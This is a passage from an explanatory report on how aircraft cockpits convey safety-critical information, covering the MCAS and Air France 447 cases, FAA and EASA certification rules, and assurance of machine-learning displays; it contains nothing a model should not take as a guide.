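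The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using them also reset it. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could act again if the sensor still showed a high angle. If a pilot reversed 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would move a net 1 degree nose-down per cycle, or 4 degrees after four cycles.

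Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic nose-down trim but not MCAS. Boeing had removed this safeguard for MCAS because a pilot approaching a stall may well be pulling back. To stop MCAS permanently, the crew had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches.

### What the Lion Air crews saw

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left angle-of-attack sensor, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker warned of a stall from takeoff onwards, and the displays warned that the left and right speed and altitude readings differed.

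MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting the trim, but the first officer made shorter corrections after taking over. An unsigned web page, *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force near the end. US certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull.

The cockpit had no light or message to show that MCAS was acting. The crew could see and hear the trim wheels turn beside their seats, but the speed trim system also turns those wheels in normal flight.

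The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about four-fifths of the MAX fleet did not have. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

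The alert might have been most useful to mechanics on the ground. On the previous day's flight, a different crew experienced the same sensor fault, used the cutout switches with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and reached their destination. If the alert had appeared, they could have reported it, giving mechanics a good reason to check the sensor. In the air, a crew unaware of MCAS could not have learned from the alert why the nose kept dropping.

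### Why the manual left MCAS out

In March 2016, a Boeing technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the manual and training. In an email that a US House committee later published, he called it "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight.

The FAA group responsible for training requirements agreed. It did not know that MCAS, which it believed operated only at high speed, had been extended to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about this change. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. A separate inspector general's report found that FAA officials had not received details of design changes, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate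 After Reforms*.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS to deal with a malfunction, because they could use the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, whatever the cause. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight did recover this way. But the checklist described continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped and started again. With the stick shaker and several other warnings active, the crew also had to work out which problem to deal with first.

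Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by 1.1 degrees. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, and considered the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause.

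### The findings and the second crash

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the nine contributing factors listed in the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators. These included wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, reliance on one sensor, the missing guidance on MCAS and the faulty disagreement alert. The investigators also criticised the sensor's repair, the maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency, so the crash cannot be blamed on the manual alone.

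After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser checklist if a faulty sensor caused the nose to pitch down. Boeing then told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after takeoff on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and MCAS again pushed the nose down.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They later restored electric trim, MCAS activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. Pilots had been told about MCAS by then, but the aircraft was still unsafe because the recovery procedure could become physically impossible before they completed it.

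The FAA cleared a revised design in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and the computer disables it for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and a light comes on if MCAS has failed. The manual describes MCAS, and pilots must practise in a simulator for a malfunction.

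These changes do much more than disclose MCAS. Limiting what it can do probably matters more than announcing when it acts, because a crew close to the ground may have little time to read a message.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had a stall warning and knew what it was for, but its logic failed in an extreme situation. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against a stall.

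The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The warning then stopped while the wings were still stalled.

The angle-of-attack sensors are small vanes that line up with the oncoming air. They need enough airflow to do this reliably, so the computer treated their readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. In simplified form, the rule was

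stall warning = angle of attack too high and measured airspeed at least 60 knots.

Rejecting angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is very low is sensible on the ground, where an aircraft moves slowly and a meaningless vane position could cause a false stall warning. But flight 447 was falling so steeply that air reached the speed probes from well below, and the measured speed dropped far below the true speed. The computer therefore rejected angle-of-attack readings that showed an extreme stall.

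This produced the opposite of helpful feedback:

| What the pilot did | Measured airspeed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the nose high | Fell below 60 knots | Stopped |
| Lowered the nose | Rose above 60 knots | Sounded again |

Lowering the nose was the first step towards recovery, but it brought back the warning. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making matters worse. The crew didn't discuss the warning, so nobody can tell whether they reasoned this way.

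Silence could mean either that the wings were not stalled or that the computer could not determine whether they were. In the terms of Heymann and Degani's test, these two states needed different responses.

### What the silence did and did not cause

The suppression of the warning cannot explain why flight 447 stalled. The warning had sounded continuously for nearly a minute before it stopped, and by then the aircraft was already descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. The silence may have made recovery less likely, but the crew were already in a very difficult position about three minutes before impact.

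AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, put the blocked speed probes and the pilots' control inputs among the first events in the Air France 447 accident. The crew recognised that the speed readings were unreliable but did not follow the checklist for that failure. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the stall warnings were false or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed.

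The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, may also have misled the crew. Its guidance bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes showed a nose-up command. Pilots who followed the bars could have believed they were doing the right thing.

AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the stall warning sounded more than 70 times during the descent, at angles of attack between 35 and 45 degrees. No instrument showed the pilots this angle directly. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) recommends that European and US regulators evaluate whether to require an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly, on the grounds that only a direct reading would let a crew quickly identify the aircraft's aerodynamic situation.

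An indicator would have been most useful before the warning stopped, when the readings were still valid. If it had followed the same 60-knot rule, it would have gone blank when the warning stopped. Designers who add an instrument therefore also need to decide what it should show when the computer treats its data as unreliable.

The BEA was slower to recommend changes to the warning itself. In 2011, it removed a draft recommendation on stall warnings from an interim report because it considered the recommendation "premature", according to Claims Journal (2011). Its final report a year later called for a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds, according to Flying.

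The warning could stay on in flight until valid readings show that the stall has ended. But if a sensor failed, a false warning could then continue for a long time, as the stick shaker did on the Lion Air flights. Another option is a separate message that stall warning is unavailable, so that the crew doesn't mistake silence for safety. But pilots who had already missed a loud warning might miss this message too.

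### The duty to disclose after 2020

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress had long encouraged the FAA to let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work. The new law requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information even where the agency has delegated certification work.

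The U.S. Code lists five categories of this information:

- how a system works and can fail if, without a command from the crew, it operates a safety-critical function needed for control or changes the flight path or airspeed
- how the autopilot and autothrottle work, fail and indicate their modes
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
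- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of the automatic systems and of other parts whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

MCAS would fall under several of these categories because it acted without a command, changed the flight path and corrected the aircraft's handling. The manufacturer must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter an earlier submission. Under this wording, the extension of MCAS to lower speeds and the quadrupling of its maximum movement would be hard to leave out.

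The law also requires the FAA to ensure that pilots' manuals describe how systems in the first category operate and what crews should do if those systems fail or behave abnormally. A manufacturer that knowingly violates the disclosure or manual requirements can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The FAA has applied the disclosure duty mainly through temporary guidance. It issued *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023) as an interim policy, which expired in November 2024. The FAA issued a second version in March 2025, almost four months after the first expired, and a third in March 2026, a week after the second expired. The statutory duty continued during both gaps.

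In its 2026 notice, the FAA says manufacturers already supply this information during certification, though they may not label it as safety-critical. It asks them to identify the information in their certification plans, update it at agreed milestones, and report a design change once they are more likely than not to adopt it. This should make a late change easier to spot, but the notice is not legally binding, and the FAA was still working on a binding rule when it issued the third version.

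The notice covers what manufacturers tell the FAA but does not explain how to apply the requirement for pilots' manuals. A regulator can therefore receive a full description of a system while the crews who fly with it still know too little about it.

The law also addresses piecemeal disclosure. At the start of certification, a manufacturer changing an existing airliner must submit one document listing all the new systems and intended changes it knows of (FAA, 2023). This gives reviewers an overview, although it can't cover changes the manufacturer thinks of later.

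### The LEAP-1B engine's load reduction device

A later case on the 737 MAX involved a mechanical device instead of a calculation. If a damaged fan makes a LEAP-1B engine shake violently, a load reduction device disconnects the fan from the rest of the engine to protect the aircraft. The maintenance manual described the device, but the pilots' manual did not.

Boeing's explanation in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024) resembled its earlier argument about MCAS. Boeing said that the device did not affect how the aircraft handled, that crews could not control it, and that its activation did not change their procedures. By that reasoning, pilots had no use for information about the device.

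But the device could fill the cockpit with smoke. When it activates, oil can enter the engine's compressor, which also supplies air to the cabin and cockpit. On 5 March 2023, birds struck the right engine of a Southwest Airlines MAX leaving Havana, and fumes entered the cabin. On 20 December, a bird struck the left engine of another Southwest MAX leaving New Orleans, and smoke entered the cockpit.

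The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how little time the New Orleans crew had. The oil in the engine's tank fell from 16.25 quarts to 3.5 within about half a minute. A valve can stop the contaminated air, but it closes automatically only after the engine core slows below 62 per cent of its reference speed, which took about 15 seconds. The crew estimated that smoke filled the cockpit within 5 seconds of appearing, and the captain could hardly see his instruments.

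Pilots can also close the valve by pulling the engine fire switch. After the first officer did this as part of the engine fire checklist, the smoke began to clear quickly. The crew could therefore limit the device's most dangerous effect, although they could not control the device itself. Boeing later updated its manuals, and EASA (2025), Europe's aviation regulator, notes that crews should now begin with the engine fire or severe damage checklist if engine trouble and smoke appear together. This change contradicts Boeing's earlier reasoning.

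The NTSB issued five recommendations in June 2025 in *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*. The only urgent one calls on the FAA to ensure that airlines tell crews about the New Orleans incident and Boeing's new instructions. The others call for software that limits the smoke, for regulators to require it, and for checks on related engines used by Airbus and the Chinese manufacturer COMAC.

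The planned software would detect that the device has activated and close the valve automatically. It would reduce the crew's workload and could act before they found the right checklist. Until airlines install it, safety depends partly on pilots knowing what the smoke means.

That knowledge was still uneven in 2026. An audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, examined a disagreement inside the FAA over temporary safety measures. One FAA team wanted to change takeoff procedures until the software was ready. Another team feared this would add to pilots' workload and create new risks, and its view prevailed.

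According to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*, pilot association officials told the auditors that some pilots might still not know about the device's effects. The auditors also found that simulators did not reproduce the device or the smoke adequately. The software was due in 2026 and was to be installed across the fleet by mid-2028. No further activations of the device had been reported as of January 2026, so the risk on any one flight appears small.

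The 2020 law might not have required the pilots' manual to describe the device. The manual requirement covers systems that operate functions needed to control the aircraft or that change its flight path or airspeed. A device that disconnects a damaged fan does not clearly do either. If its manufacturer expected the smoke to be hazardous, the law would require a report to the FAA, but not necessarily a description for pilots.

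A written description may also not prepare pilots well enough. In the NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026), the New Orleans captain says classroom discussions of stress and surprise did not prepare him for the real event. In existing training, an instructor may just announce that the cockpit is filling with smoke. The NTSB recommends realistic simulations instead, and has tested lenses that fit inside a breathing mask and reproduce the loss of visibility.

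## Certifying that displayed safety information is correct and usable

Simulator training helps crews only if the cockpit gives them correct information that they can use in time. Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer must show the regulator that the cockpit does this. In the US rules for airliners, section 25.1302 covers whether crews can use the equipment, section 25.1309 covers what happens when it fails, and section 25.1322 covers alerts.

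### Usable, predictable and in time

Section 25.1302, which dates from 2013, requires the manufacturer to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely do every task it is meant for. Information must be clear, precise enough for the task, and as easy to reach as the task's urgency demands. Where the equipment's behaviour matters for flying the aircraft, it must be predictable, and the crew must be able to intervene. The equipment must also, as far as practicable, help crews deal with the mistakes they are likely to make.

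An autopilot that silently disarms its own altitude capture, like the one in the NASA study, would be hard to defend under this rule. The rule doesn't prescribe how to prove that behaviour is predictable, but Heymann and Degani's search for mismatches could supply part of the evidence.

Section 25.1309 used to require "warning information" about unsafe conditions. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised several airliner rules, changed this to "information" that lets the crew act in time. A manufacturer can now rely on a natural cue, such as aircraft shaking, if it shows that the cue works and comes early enough. The manufacturer would also have to consider whether pilots might misread the cue, as the crew of Air France flight 447 may have done.

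The same revision includes two requirements to tell crews about margins:

- An airliner must show the crew when its primary flight controls are near the limit of what they can do. The elevators came close to such a limit in the NASA experiment with the faulty stabiliser.
- An airliner's structure normally has to withstand 1.5 times the highest load that engineers expect in service. If a system failure reduces this factor below 1.25, the crew must receive an indication.

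Section 25.1322 originally covered only the colours of warning, caution and advisory lights. The FAA's *Warning Caution and Advisory Lights* (2002) called the section outdated, partly because it omitted sounds and did not rank alerts that occur together. The working group that took on the revision proposed in 2004 that alerts should attract attention through at least two senses.

The current rule, in force since 2011, applies that requirement to warnings and cautions. It also ranks alerts by urgency and requires manufacturers to limit false and unnecessary ones. The crew must be able to silence a faulty alert that distracts them, and the cockpit must then show clearly that it is silenced.

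European rules use the same section numbers and differ mostly in wording. EASA, the European regulator, has had much of the new section 25.1309 in its rules since 2003. US manufacturers who sell abroad already had to comply with the European version, so the FAA expected the 2024 changes to cost them little or nothing.

### How rare a failure has to be

Section 25.1309 allows a failure to be more or less likely depending on how much harm it could do. The FAA gives these classes and approximate probabilities:

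| Class | Possible effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

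In addition, no single failure may have a catastrophic result, however unlikely that failure is.

For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million flight hours annually. A failure that occurs at the maximum rate allowed for its class would happen in this fleet about 30 times a year if major, about once every three years if hazardous and about once every 330 years if catastrophic.

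The older US guidance put major and hazardous failures in one class. Manufacturers had separated them for years, following a 2002 draft that the FAA had not formally adopted. The FAA's 2014 circular on cockpit displays, AC 25-11B, also used the newer classes, and the 2024 revision added them to the regulations.

### Lost and misleading readings

If a reading disappears, the pilots know that they need another source. If it is wrong but believable, they may act on it. The FAA therefore often puts misleading information in a more severe class than lost information. The circular gives these examples:

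| Information | Class if lost | Class if misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and bank, on both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Altitude, on both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Vertical speed, for both pilots | Major | Major |
| Required readings for one engine | Major | Major |
| Required readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

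The severity class depends on what else the crew can use. Misleading pitch and bank on one pilot's display is hazardous rather than catastrophic because the other pilot's display and a standby instrument still work. If the standby instrument also fails, the situation is catastrophic because the crew may not be able to tell which of the two main displays is right. Misleading airspeed on both main displays is catastrophic when the crew has also lost the stall or overspeed warning.

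The required engine readings are the one pilots use to set thrust and any others they need to keep the engine within its limits. If these readings disappear for more than one engine during takeoff, the crew may try to stop at high speed, which the FAA generally considers hazardous. The crew also loses its means of backing up the engine controls.

Misleading engine readings are classed as catastrophic mainly because of the thrust reading. If it is too high during takeoff, the engines are producing less thrust than the pilots think, and the aircraft may run off the runway or hit an obstacle. In January 1982, ice blocked pressure probes in both engines of Air Florida flight 90, so the thrust gauges read far too high. The aircraft, which also had ice on its wings, hit a bridge shortly after leaving Washington. The first officer had noticed during the takeoff run that the engine readings didn't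 look right, but the captain continued.

The FAA has debated this classification many times and kept it. However, the class describes the worst outcome in a group of failures, so a manufacturer could argue that misleading oil temperature readings belong in a milder class than misleading thrust readings.

These classes were still current in late 2025, when the FAA listed the 2014 circular as active. An undated FAA draft change would update the circular's references to the guidance on section 25.1309 but would not replace the pages with the engine classes.

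### When the display is the main protection

The engine classes assume that an automatic control, such as a FADEC, is protecting the engine when the display fails. According to the FAA, this kind of control keeps the engine safe at any thrust lever position, so the crew and their readings are only a backup.

If the crew's readings are the main protection instead, losing them for more than one engine becomes catastrophic. The highest acceptable probability then falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion per flight hour, even though the display may be identical. For the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, this lowers the limit from one such loss every three years to one every 330 years.

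The FAA classes the loss as hazardous even with automatic control, because a single failure or error can defeat the protection a typical engine control provides. Whether the control protects the limit also needs checking for each reading, because on most airliner engines it doesn't do so for exhaust gas temperature.

A manufacturer also has to consider the engine control and the display failing together. Suppose the control is degraded for one flight hour in 10,000, and the crew loses the readings for one hour in 10 million. If the failures are independent, they coincide for one hour in 100 billion. But if a single electrical fault causes both, that figure doesn't apply, and the crew loses the readings when they need them.

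### Replacing a wrong reading with a missing one

Since a wrong reading is often more dangerous than a missing one, the FAA recommends that manufacturers monitor the most important flight information. Where possible, the monitor should check whether a sensor's value is within a plausible range, recent enough and marked as valid. If it detects an error, the display should remove the value or put an X through it so the crew can't use it by mistake.

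A monitor reduces how often the crew sees a wrong reading, but it doesn't supply a correct one. Suppose a display computer produces a wrong engine reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and the monitor catches all but one error in 10,000. The crew sees a misleading reading once in a billion hours, which is acceptable even for a catastrophic failure. But they still lose the reading about once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a hazardous failure, so the aircraft also needs a second source for the reading.

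A monitor that checks data for errors can also remove correct values, as happened with the angle-of-attack readings on Air France flight 447. Stricter checks catch more errors but also reject more good data.

The computer that calculates a value should not also flag it as wrong, because one fault could then both corrupt the value and disable the flag. A second computer of the same type may not be enough, since identical processors can share a design fault. The FAA has the same concern about standby instruments, which might share power supplies or air pressure ports with the main displays.

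A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, because its failure has no visible effect until a wrong value appears. Engineers call this a latent failure. The FAA tightened the rules for such failures in 2024. If a latent failure and one further failure could together be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that adding another safeguard is impractical, that the probability of the latent failure being present is no more than 1 in 1,000, and that, if it is present, the chance of the catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

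Suppose a monitor fails unnoticed once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Just before each test, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has failed. The display computer may then produce a wrong value no more than once in a million hours, because

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a billion.

If mechanics tested the monitor only every 10,000 hours, the chance that it had failed would rise to about 1 in 100, which the rule doesn't allow. The manufacturer has to make such tests mandatory maintenance where they are needed to prevent the failure.

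The US and European rules differ slightly on latent failures. Both require manufacturers to eliminate dangerous ones where practical, or at least shorten the time they can go unnoticed. The FAA waives this if the system would meet the probability limits even with the latent failure present, but the European text has no such exception.

Failure flags also have to stay visible when the display changes automatically. When an aircraft is in an unusual attitude, such as a steep bank, some displays remove less important information to make recovery easier. In its draft change, the FAA adds that the simplified display should still show failure flags and comparison alerts for any required flight information that remains on the main display. A false reading may have led the crew into the unusual attitude, so they may need the flag most at that moment.

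### What software assurance can show

Engineers can use service records to estimate how often a sensor breaks, but software doesn't wear out. If it contains an error, it will make the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. Regulators therefore accept evidence about how carefully developers wrote and tested the software, instead of a failure rate.

The aviation standard DO-178C has five assurance levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B for hazardous failures and level C for major ones. Level D is for minor failures, defined in a Federal Register proposal as ones the crew can easily handle. The 2024 regulation doesn't define minor failures. Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

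When several functions share a screen, the software that controls their windows needs at least the level of the most critical function. For example, if a level A speed scale and a level D page share a screen, the FAA wants the window software to meet level A, because a fault in it could hide or corrupt the speed scale.

At level A, developers have to show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In simplified form, the stall warning on flight 447 depended on two conditions, so three tests would be enough:

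| Angle of attack too high? | Measured speed at least 60 knots? | Specified result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Warning |
| No | Yes | No warning |
| Yes | No | No warning |

Software that stayed silent in the third test would pass, because the designers had specified silence. Even the highest level of software assurance can't show that the specification is right for a deep stall. Software that correctly calculates a limit from an unsuitable formula would also pass.

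### When a tool is only "advisory"

A manufacturer may describe a display as advisory, meaning that pilots should not depend on it alone, but that description alone does not determine how pilots will use it. Collision-avoidance instructions are called resolution advisories, for example, yet pilots are expected to follow them promptly. In the Delft display experiment, one pilot relied on a new mark instead of the windshear procedure.

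Section 25.1309 covers both required and optional equipment. If a fault in an optional display would reduce safety, the FAA requires the display to perform as intended. A passenger entertainment screen is allowed to stop working as long as it doesn't endanger the aircraft or interfere with anything that matters for safety.

The safety class of a display error depends on how the crew uses the information. The FAA classes a misleading flight path symbol on one pilot's display as major, but may class it as more severe depending on how the symbol is used and the phase of flight. Misleading instructions for a crew procedure can be classed anywhere from major to catastrophic. If a manufacturer assumes that pilots will check an advisory display against another instrument, it therefore needs evidence that they do, particularly when they are busy.

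### The case for a less certain indicator

Strict requirements can also keep useful information out of the cockpit. Angle-of-attack indicators have long been available for light aircraft, but the cost and effort of approval discouraged owners from installing them. In February 2014, the FAA introduced a simpler approval procedure for indicators that supplement the airspeed indicator and stall warning. Manufacturers could apply with a letter certifying that the design met an ASTM standard and that they produced it under a suitable quality system.

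The argument for accepting less assurance is that aircraft would often have no such indicator otherwise. Suppose light aircraft have 5 fatal stalls per million flight hours and an indicator would prevent one of them, but would also mislead pilots 10 times. If one in 100 of these errors causes a fatal stall, the indicator adds 0.1 fatal stalls per million hours, for a net reduction of 0.9.

But if pilots trust the indicator so much that one in five of its errors is fatal, it causes 2 fatal stalls and prevents only 1. This invented example shows why the case for lower assurance depends on pilots continuing to use their other instruments. The FAA's simplified procedure doesn't establish how well they do this.

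The argument is also weaker for airliners, which have far fewer fatal stalls per flight hour, so a new indicator could prevent fewer of them. The argument no longer applies if a manufacturer connects the indicator to an automatic control. An automatic control like the original MCAS acts directly on a doubtful reading, which a pilot could first compare with the airspeed and the feel of the aircraft.

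### Testing displays with crews

A display that always shows the right value can still fail if crews misunderstand it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Display Information Elements and Features* (2013) collects the FAA's advice on section 25.1302. If pilots can detect an abnormal value only by watching it, the display should normally use a format such as a dial or scale, which shows rates and trends better than digits do. Digits are better for tasks that require an exact value, but the FAA notes that pilots may find it hard to judge the margin to a limit from a number alone.

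Manufacturers can check some of this on paper, for example by listing every place where a value appears and making sure the formats agree. They should also explain what they expect the crew to conclude and do when two sources conflict. For a warning stick like the one tested at Delft, they would have to explain whether pilots should follow the stick or the speed scale when the two disagree.

Paper analysis isn't enough for new ways of managing what appears on a display. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the manufacturer should test typical situations in a simulator or in flight to show that crews can manage the information.

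Researchers could test a normally hidden engine reading with airline pilots who did not help design the display. The pilots receive the usual training and fly several routine flights. On one flight, the researchers degrade the engine control without warning the crew, so that the reading appears. They measure how long the pilots take to notice it, whether the pilots understand that they now have to protect the engine, and how much margin is left when they act. Other crews experience a failure in which the reading doesn't appear or shows a wrong value.

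The simulator also has to reproduce all the failure's other effects, including any other warnings. Otherwise the pilots have an easier task than a real crew, as in Boeing's tests of MCAS, and may respond faster than a real crew would.

Tests can also show that the manufacturer has put a failure in the wrong severity class. The FAA recommends laboratory, simulator or flight tests when the severity of a failure needs confirmation. If the manufacturer expects the crew to deal with a failure, the available information must let them detect it and start the right response. If a pilot responds far too slowly in a test, as one did in Boeing's 2012 test of MCAS, the manufacturer has to change the design or show that the failure is rare enough for the more severe class.

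Crew tests can't establish failure probabilities as small as those for equipment. If ten crews all respond correctly, the share of crews who would fail could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. Showing that the share is below 5 per cent would take 59 crews, all responding correctly. A manufacturer can therefore use crew tests to find a confusing display, but a safety assessment that needs pilots to respond correctly 999 times in 1,000 requires an additional safeguard.

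## Approving displays fed by machine learning

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, assumes that engineers can trace each line of code to a written requirement. This is simple for a subcooling monitor, where a line of code carries out the requirement to subtract the coolant temperature from the boiling point. A neural network has no comparable line, because its code multiplies inputs by stored numbers and adds up the results. Much the same code could estimate a grid's margin or recognise a runway, depending on the stored numbers. Those numbers come from training, and no written requirement explains any individual value.

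Code coverage is also weaker evidence for a neural network than for conventional software, because a single test case may run almost every line of the network's code. Developers can therefore reach full coverage without learning how accurate the network is. SAE International's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI.

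Besides the difficulty of tracing requirements, EASA (2026) points out that a learned model's performance depends heavily on its training data and the data it receives in use. A requirement for a learned estimate must therefore state both an accuracy and the conditions in which that accuracy applies, such as an error below 50 MW in 95 per cent of cases when demand is between 600 and 1,600 MW.

The conditions in which a machine learning system is designed to operate are called its operational design domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the domain also guides developers in selecting and preparing the data. A condition missing from the domain can therefore go unnoticed. If nobody lists ice, the training and test data may both lack flights in icy conditions, so the model can pass every test and still fail in ice.

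### Learning assurance and its present ceiling

The most detailed guidance comes from EASA, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). EASA asks for "learning assurance" for the parts that developers train instead of program. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model works on data it has not seen, and that it stays reliable when conditions vary. Conventional software around the model still has to meet the usual standards.

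EASA also limits how much may depend on a learned model. For now, it will accept models trained on labelled examples only at assurance level C or below, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. Misleading pitch and bank values on both pilots' main displays could be catastrophic, so a learned estimate of them would need level A, and EASA would not accept it. Misleading vertical speed is only a major failure, so a learned estimate of that could qualify.

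Engineers can often assign one part of a system a lower assurance level if an independent part guards against its errors. EASA does not allow this within the learned component, so a conventional safeguard would have to be outside that component to justify a lower level.

### What the user should be told

How much explanation EASA expects depends on what the system does. At level 1A, it only adds information, such as by marking nearby aircraft for a pilot, and the existing rules for displays are enough. At level 1B, it helps someone choose, for example by recommending a diversion airport. At level 2, it can also act while a person oversees and can override it. A learned safety limit would be at level 1B if operators use it to decide what to do.

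From level 1B upwards, the explanation should let users judge whether an output is appropriate. Detail alone may not achieve this, as the student experiment with uncrewed vehicles showed. The explanation could include the system's goal, the factors it considered and their weights, the sources of its data, and the assumptions behind its training. EASA leaves the developer to decide which of these to include and how much detail suits the user's expertise and the time available. The crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, for instance, because the aircraft will then fly differently. In an emergency, a full explanation may have to wait.

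EASA also suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail. This saves them time, but those who trust it too much would then see the least evidence against it. Where a system lets users adjust the level of detail, EASA wants them to be able to do so for explanations too. In an earlier experiment, however, people who could choose the level of detail did not make more accurate decisions.

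The hardest requirement to meet, which EASA states in one sentence, is that developers should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA offers no method for doing so, although it gives methods for most of its other objectives on explanations. The requirement is hardest to meet for neural networks, whose explanations are usually approximations.

### Watching the conditions and the confidence

A developer can test a model only in the conditions it is meant for, so EASA wants the system to check during operation that those conditions still hold. The system should monitor whether its inputs are within the tested domain, its outputs are within expected bounds, and its confidence is high enough.

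EASA wants a check on the distribution of inputs as well as their range. Suppose a grid model's training cases cover demand from 600 to 1,600 MW and solar output from 0 to 800 MW. Demand of 1,500 MW and solar output of 700 MW are both in range, but if only 12 of 40,000 training cases combined such high values, the model has had little chance to learn that combination. A distribution check could flag this input, which a range check would pass.

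A flag helps only if people know how to respond to it, so EASA asks for training and procedures that cover the monitor's possible outputs. It also asks that users get information about unsafe conditions early enough to correct them.

The system should also make data available for recording from the moment it starts operating. Airlines can use these records to check how crews use the system, developers can look for drift in its inputs, and investigators can reconstruct an accident, which requires memory that survives a crash. The records should cover the user's interactions with the system as well as its inputs and outputs, since an investigator who had only the calculated limit could not tell whether the crew had seen it.

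### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA divides human-AI teaming into two forms. In cooperation (level 2A), the system follows a division of tasks set in advance and helps people reach their own goal. In collaboration (level 2B), people and the system share information about the situation and can change their strategy and the division of tasks as they work.

Besides producing a good estimate, a collaborating system might have to assess a solution that the pilot proposes, or give reasons for a different one. It also needs its own record of the aircraft, the surroundings and the pilot's state. EASA calls this record a "situation representation" instead of "situation awareness" to avoid personifying the system.

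If such a system acts on a limit by itself, the operator also needs to know which tasks it has taken over. A display designed for a fixed division of tasks may not show this if the division can change during flight.

The pilots' association ECA considers black-box systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to explain a model well enough, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The ECA's position would rule out many neural networks. EASA's is more workable for modest uses, but the safeguards around the model then have to compensate for what engineers cannot explain.

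### Draft rules and a draft standard

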